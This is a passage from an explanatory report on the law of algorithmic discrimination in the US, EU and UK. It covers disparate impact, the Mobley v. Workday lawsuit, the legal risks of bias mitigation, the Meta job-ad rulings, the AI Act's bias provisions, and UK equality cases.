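The office's position on causation is well supported, because Congress kept that requirement in 1991. Its reading of business necessity is much harder to defend. Congress passed the 1991 Act partly to undo *Wards Cove*, a 1989 decision that had made it easier for employers to justify their practices, and said it was restoring the concept of business necessity from *Griggs* and other earlier cases. The constitutional question remains open because the Supreme Court expressly declined to settle it in *Ricci*.

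For now the opinion guides federal agencies, not courts. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion does not amend Title VII and that private and state-law claims are still available. The office also left age discrimination out of its opinion, reasoning that the Constitution treats age differently from race. Disparate-impact claims also remain available in housing, where the Supreme Court upheld them in 2015. Since courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of statutes, borrowers can still ask a judge to read the credit law differently from the consumer bureau.

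The four-fifths rule may not last as federal policy. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC plans to rescind the 1978 guidelines that contain it, and that the agency's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Other agencies could go on using the guidelines, and courts and auditors could still calculate the same ratio.

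### Mobley v. Workday

The largest test of these rules in AI hiring is a private lawsuit. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Workday is a vendor and did not turn him down itself, but in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. If that theory holds, a vendor can't rely entirely on its customers to defend its model.

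In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which more than 15,000 people have joined by opting in. Workday has since failed to get claims dismissed, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The judge also said Workday's argument that California's civil rights laws didn't apply was "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

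On 10 November 2026 Workday filed two court papers arguing that applicants should not be allowed to sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises and quotes them. In one, Workday opposes nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, which it says would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". In the other, it asks the judge to break up the age collective, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. Mills gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027.

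The argument about group claims is also about how to measure disparities. The applicants challenge three features, which compare CVs with job postings, measure how well an application matches a vacancy, and find past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built these features and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If so, a single impact ratio pooled across all customers could hide disparities or create apparent ones. But an applicant who has to prove the effect of one configuration at one employer may never have enough data. The judge has not yet decided whether the software discriminated.

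The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion doesn't address the collective's claim because that claim concerns age. The claims of the proposed race and sex classes are more vulnerable if a court adopts the office's reasoning.

### Whether the law looks inside a model

A disparate impact claim depends on decisions, so a plaintiff needn't show how a model represents race or sex. A company can't defend a gap in approvals by showing that it has removed an internal association from the model, because the gap would still exist. Such evidence might help explain what caused the gap.

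A disparate treatment claim can depend on how a model works internally. Credit law generally forbids using race or a close proxy for it as a variable. Relman Colfax, which monitored Upstart's lending model, describes a close proxy as a variable that helps a model predict solely or largely because it correlates with a protected trait. A variable can correlate with a protected trait without being a close proxy, much as a probe can extract information from a model that the model doesn't use. Some of Upstart's variables were good at predicting whether a borrower was 62 or older, but the monitor found no evidence that this was why they helped predict repayment.

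The monitor tested the model's input variables one at a time. It acknowledged that a machine-learning model can combine harmless inputs into an internal variable that works as a proxy, and that its method would not detect this. The legal concept of a proxy could therefore cover variables inside a model, even though the standard test examines only the inputs.

In the mortgage experiment, Gemma-3 encoded the race that a name suggested but approved both groups equally. A race signal that has no effect on approvals adds nothing to the model's predictions, so it would not fit the monitor's definition of a close proxy. A plaintiff would have a much better case with paired applications where changing the name changed the decision. Even then, a court would have to decide whether a model's response to a name can count as its owner's intent to discriminate.

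### Whether mitigation can itself be discrimination

Some forms of mitigation carry a clear legal risk. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or use different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If Elena's score came from such a test, her employer couldn't pass women at 3.7 and men at 4.0. LinkedIn's re-ranking used each candidate's gender to fill the list, so an employer that selected people the same way would invite a legal challenge on similar grounds.

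Upstart's treatment of colleges is harder to classify because it takes into account the racial make-up of the college but not the applicant's own race. Upstart adjusted graduates' average incomes so that minority-serving colleges, which it defined as those where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial group, equaled other colleges on average. For example, if the average is $40,000 at minority-serving colleges and $50,000 at other colleges, a minority-serving college with an average of $44,000 is 10% above its group's average, so the model would treat it like a college outside that group with an average of $55,000.

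A developer choosing between finished models uses race only to compare their results, and neither model needs race as an input. The Office of Legal Counsel nevertheless argues that even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, a lender that chooses a model because its racial gap is smaller could be liable to applicants whom the other model would have approved.

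That position is hard to reconcile with the statute. An employer can lose a disparate-impact case by refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity, and the office keeps this step in its own framework, so it would be strange if accepting that alternative were also illegal. In *Ricci*, the Court objected to a city throwing out exam results after people had taken the test, but it also wrote that an employer may consider, before using a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. Comparing models before launch looks much more like designing a test than discarding its results, though a court could still disagree if the employer gave up accuracy to reach a chosen racial mix.

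Federal agencies are withdrawing support even for voluntary measures. CUPA-HR, an association for human resources staff in higher education, reports that the EEOC voted on 29 June 2026 to rescind its guidelines on affirmative action. The guidelines had encouraged employers to act on potential adverse impact without first establishing that they had broken the law.

Editing race out of a model's representations is easier to defend when the aim is to stop the race suggested by a name from changing the decision. A challenger could still call the edit race-conscious, because engineers need group labels to find the direction that encodes race, and the edit changes each application's representation according to how strongly it signals a group. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, the uncorrected models favoured Black candidates and women. The Supreme Court held in 2025 that Title VII protects majority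 and minority groups equally, so an employer that left such a preference in place could face a claim from white or male applicants.

The purpose of the edit would be less clear if engineers kept adjusting it until selection rates matched across groups. An employer's safest record would show that the old model had a flaw apart from its group results, such as penalizing career breaks when they did not predict performance. It would also show that the new model predicts at least as well and that the employer chose it before knowing which applicants would gain or lose.

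## What European law asks developers and deployers to show

In the European Union, two kinds of law apply to bias in a system like the one that rejected Elena. Equality law concerns the system's effects on people and requires the company to justify them. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, mostly requires companies to follow certain procedures when they build and use the system, and a company could follow them all and still lose a discrimination case.

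### Indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination resembles disparate treatment in the United States, and companies can rarely justify it under EU law. Indirect discrimination, which is closer to disparate impact, occurs when a seemingly neutral criterion or practice puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion or practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

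Suppose Elena applied in an EU country to an employer whose cut-off let through 4% of women and 8% of men. Hiring people who will do the job well is a legitimate aim. As in the United States, the employer would need evidence that the scores predict performance. That evidence would show that the cut-off is an appropriate means to that aim. The cut-off isn't necessary if a less discriminatory alternative would work as well.

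Elena only has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The employer then has to prove that there was none. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied this idea to an opaque pay system in 1989, in a case about the Danish manufacturer Danfoss, whose workers could not tell how the company calculated their pay supplements. The Court held that if a pay system completely lacks transparency, and women earn less on average across a relatively large number of workers, the employer has to show that the system does not discriminate. An employer that cannot explain its software's scores is in a similar position.

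In *Recruiter of computer?*, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens (the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights) warns employers that they are responsible when an algorithm they use discriminates, even by accident, so blaming the vendor is unlikely to help them.

### Statistics without a fixed ratio

EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Courts consider whether the figures cover enough people, whether chance or a short-term fluctuation could explain them, and whether the difference is significant. These questions would be easy to answer in Elena's case, because 200 of 5,000 women cleared the cut-off, compared with 400 of 5,000 men.

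*Seymour-Smith* (1999), a harder case, concerned a British rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. When the rule took effect in 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court of Justice said this difference did not seem considerable, but that a smaller gap could indicate discrimination if it persisted over a long period. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, found that the gap had lasted long enough to do so. The government still won because it had justified the rule. A vendor relying on a ratio of 0.89 therefore also needs to know how long the gap has lasted.

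Applicants seldom have the employer's figures. In *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), the Court of Justice accepted that a worker who can't easily obtain them may use general statistics about the labour market. Elena could use national figures on career breaks, provided she knew that the model penalised such breaks. Finding that out may be the hardest part. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, though a court may take into account a complete refusal to disclose information. *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025) reports that campaigners who asked France's family benefits agency about its risk-scoring system received the code of earlier models, but not the current one, and a list of variables with parts blacked out.

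### Two rulings on Facebook's job advertisements

Complainants in the Netherlands and France avoided this problem by testing a system from outside. In 2022 and 2023, the campaign group Global Witness bought Facebook advertisements for real jobs in several countries and recorded who saw them. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs stereotypically held by men, such as mechanic, while women made up 78.6% of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher.

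These figures combine several countries and don't show how many men and women were eligible to see each advertisement. But the skew is very large. If the eligible audience had been half men and half women, the first figure would give a variance of 0.41 under the formula in Meta's US settlement, which set its looser threshold at 0.10.

Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which ruled against Meta's Irish subsidiary on 18 February 2025. Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, summarises the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The Institute held that showing people job advertisements is a service, so equality law covers it. The tests created a presumption of indirect discrimination,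 which Meta failed to rebut. The Institute also held that Meta had a duty to monitor how far its algorithm stereotypes people and to neutralise the effect, and had not shown that it did so.

Meta's statements hurt its case. In *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, Dotto quotes the Institute's finding that Meta acknowledged that gender "can be part of the algorithm" and did not refute that this could promote stereotyping. Meta would have needed evidence about the model or its results to defend itself, even though the complainants needed no access to the model.

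The Institute said Meta must revise the algorithm. Its rulings are not binding, but experts told Dotto that a court would have to consider this one if the dispute went further. The ruling did not compensate women who had missed job advertisements, and it set no target comparable to those in the US settlement.

France's Défenseur des droits, an independent public watchdog, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025, finding that the system treats users differently because of their gender and that this is indirect discrimination. Global Witness had brought the case with two women's organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. The Défenseur recommended that Meta deliver job advertisements without discrimination and report back within three months. It can publicise a company's failure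 to comply but cannot fine it. Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

Meta would have had trouble arguing in either case that the skew was necessary, because in 2023 it had extended its Variance Reduction System to job advertisements in the United States. Imana and colleagues' test suggested that the employment version corrects less than the housing version, but it is still evidence that a less discriminatory way of delivering advertisements was available. Neither ruling has led to published measurements of whether European women now see more advertisements for mechanic jobs.

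### What the AI Act asks for

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. The Act distinguishes between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it. Elena's employer is a deployer. The table covers the provisions that most directly concern bias, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

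| Provision | Who it applies to | What it asks for | Process or measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Providers | Examine training and test data for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them | Process |
| Article 4a | Providers and deployers | Nothing; it permits them to use sensitive data to find and correct bias | Neither |
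| Article 15 | Providers of systems that keep learning after release | Eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs | A result, but with no measure or limit |
| Article 26 | Deployers | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and use suitable input data where they control the data | Process |
| Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers | Assess the risks to fundamental rights before first use | Process |
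| Article 72 | Providers | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life | Process |

None of these provisions sets a maximum disparity, but the Act requires the provider's technical documentation to include the metrics used to assess "potentially discriminatory impacts", along with dated and signed test reports. Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, and to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. This should make it harder to try many measures and report the best one. But providers choose their own thresholds, so one might accept an impact ratio of 0.9 and another 0.7.

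Article 15 addresses feedback loops in systems that go on learning after release. For example, if recruitment software learns from which candidates recruiters interview and ranks women low, recruiters interview fewer women, and the new interview data reinforces the low ranking. A vendor who retrains the model once a year on the same interview records could create the same loop, but Article 15 would not cover it. The relevant provision would be Article 10, which requires providers to look especially for cases where outputs influence future inputs.

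Deployers have lighter duties. Under Article 26, Elena's employer would have to suspend use of its software and inform the provider and the authorities if it had reason to think the software posed a risk of discrimination. A city that screens welfare applications, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check, would also have to carry out the Article 27 assessment, but a private firm that screens CVs would not.

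### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A company can't measure a racial disparity without some information about race, but EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. (Sex and age are not in this category, so Elena's employer could compare women and men without a special exemption.) The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to correct bias. The Omnibus moved this permission to the new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to the makers and users of other AI systems. The article states that it does not oblige this wider group to look for bias.

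To meet the conditions, the company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also protect the data it uses, for instance by replacing names with codes, and record why it needed that data.

Two of the conditions could make it harder to check whether mitigation worked. The first requires the company to delete the data once it has corrected the bias. A company that deleted its group labels after a successful test would have to collect new ones to test again. Later tests can matter, because Amsterdam discovered only in a live pilot that its correction had not held. The second condition forbids other parties to access the data. Read literally, this would force an outside auditor to send tests to the company and accept the totals it returned, as Lighthouse Reports had to do.

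Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies can also request the documentation that companies keep under the Act by asking the market surveillance authority for it. The authority must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary. A provider's own test reports could then supply the facts that shift the burden of proof in a discrimination case.

### Dates and standards

Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, signed on 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, postponed them. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, lending and public benefits apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 72, but that article has little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply. Article 4a already applies,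 so companies can use sensitive data to prepare.

The Act's high-risk requirements apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. A vendor that sells its CV-screening software to even one customer before 2 December 2027 can therefore go on selling the same model without meeting them. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Equality law applies whether or not a model is redesigned, but the exemption could still discourage mitigation, because redesigning an old model to reduce bias might bring it under the Act.

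Technical standards are supposed to fill in what the Act leaves open. The Act presumes that a system complies with a requirement if it meets the corresponding harmonised standard, a specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. These bodies missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, and describes the rest as still in development. Providers therefore have no official standard on which disparities to measure or how to test for them. Even after such a standard is published, meeting it will create a presumption of compliance only with the AI Act, and a court could still find indirect discrimination.

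### The United Kingdom

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only in the United Kingdom, but the Equality Act 2010 has much the same test for indirect discrimination as EU law, and the burden of proof can shift in the same way. Public bodies must also consider equality when making decisions. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The Department for Work and Pensions did test a model that flags possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. It released the results after a freedom of information request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, and the *Guardian* reported them in December 2024. The department had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality,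 but it withheld which groups the model selected too often and had not tested for race or sex. It had earlier said that the system raised no immediate concerns about discrimination, partly because a person makes the final decision. To rely on that human decision in court, the department would need to show how often its staff overrule the model for each group, and that the remaining disparity is proportionate to the fraud the model prevents.
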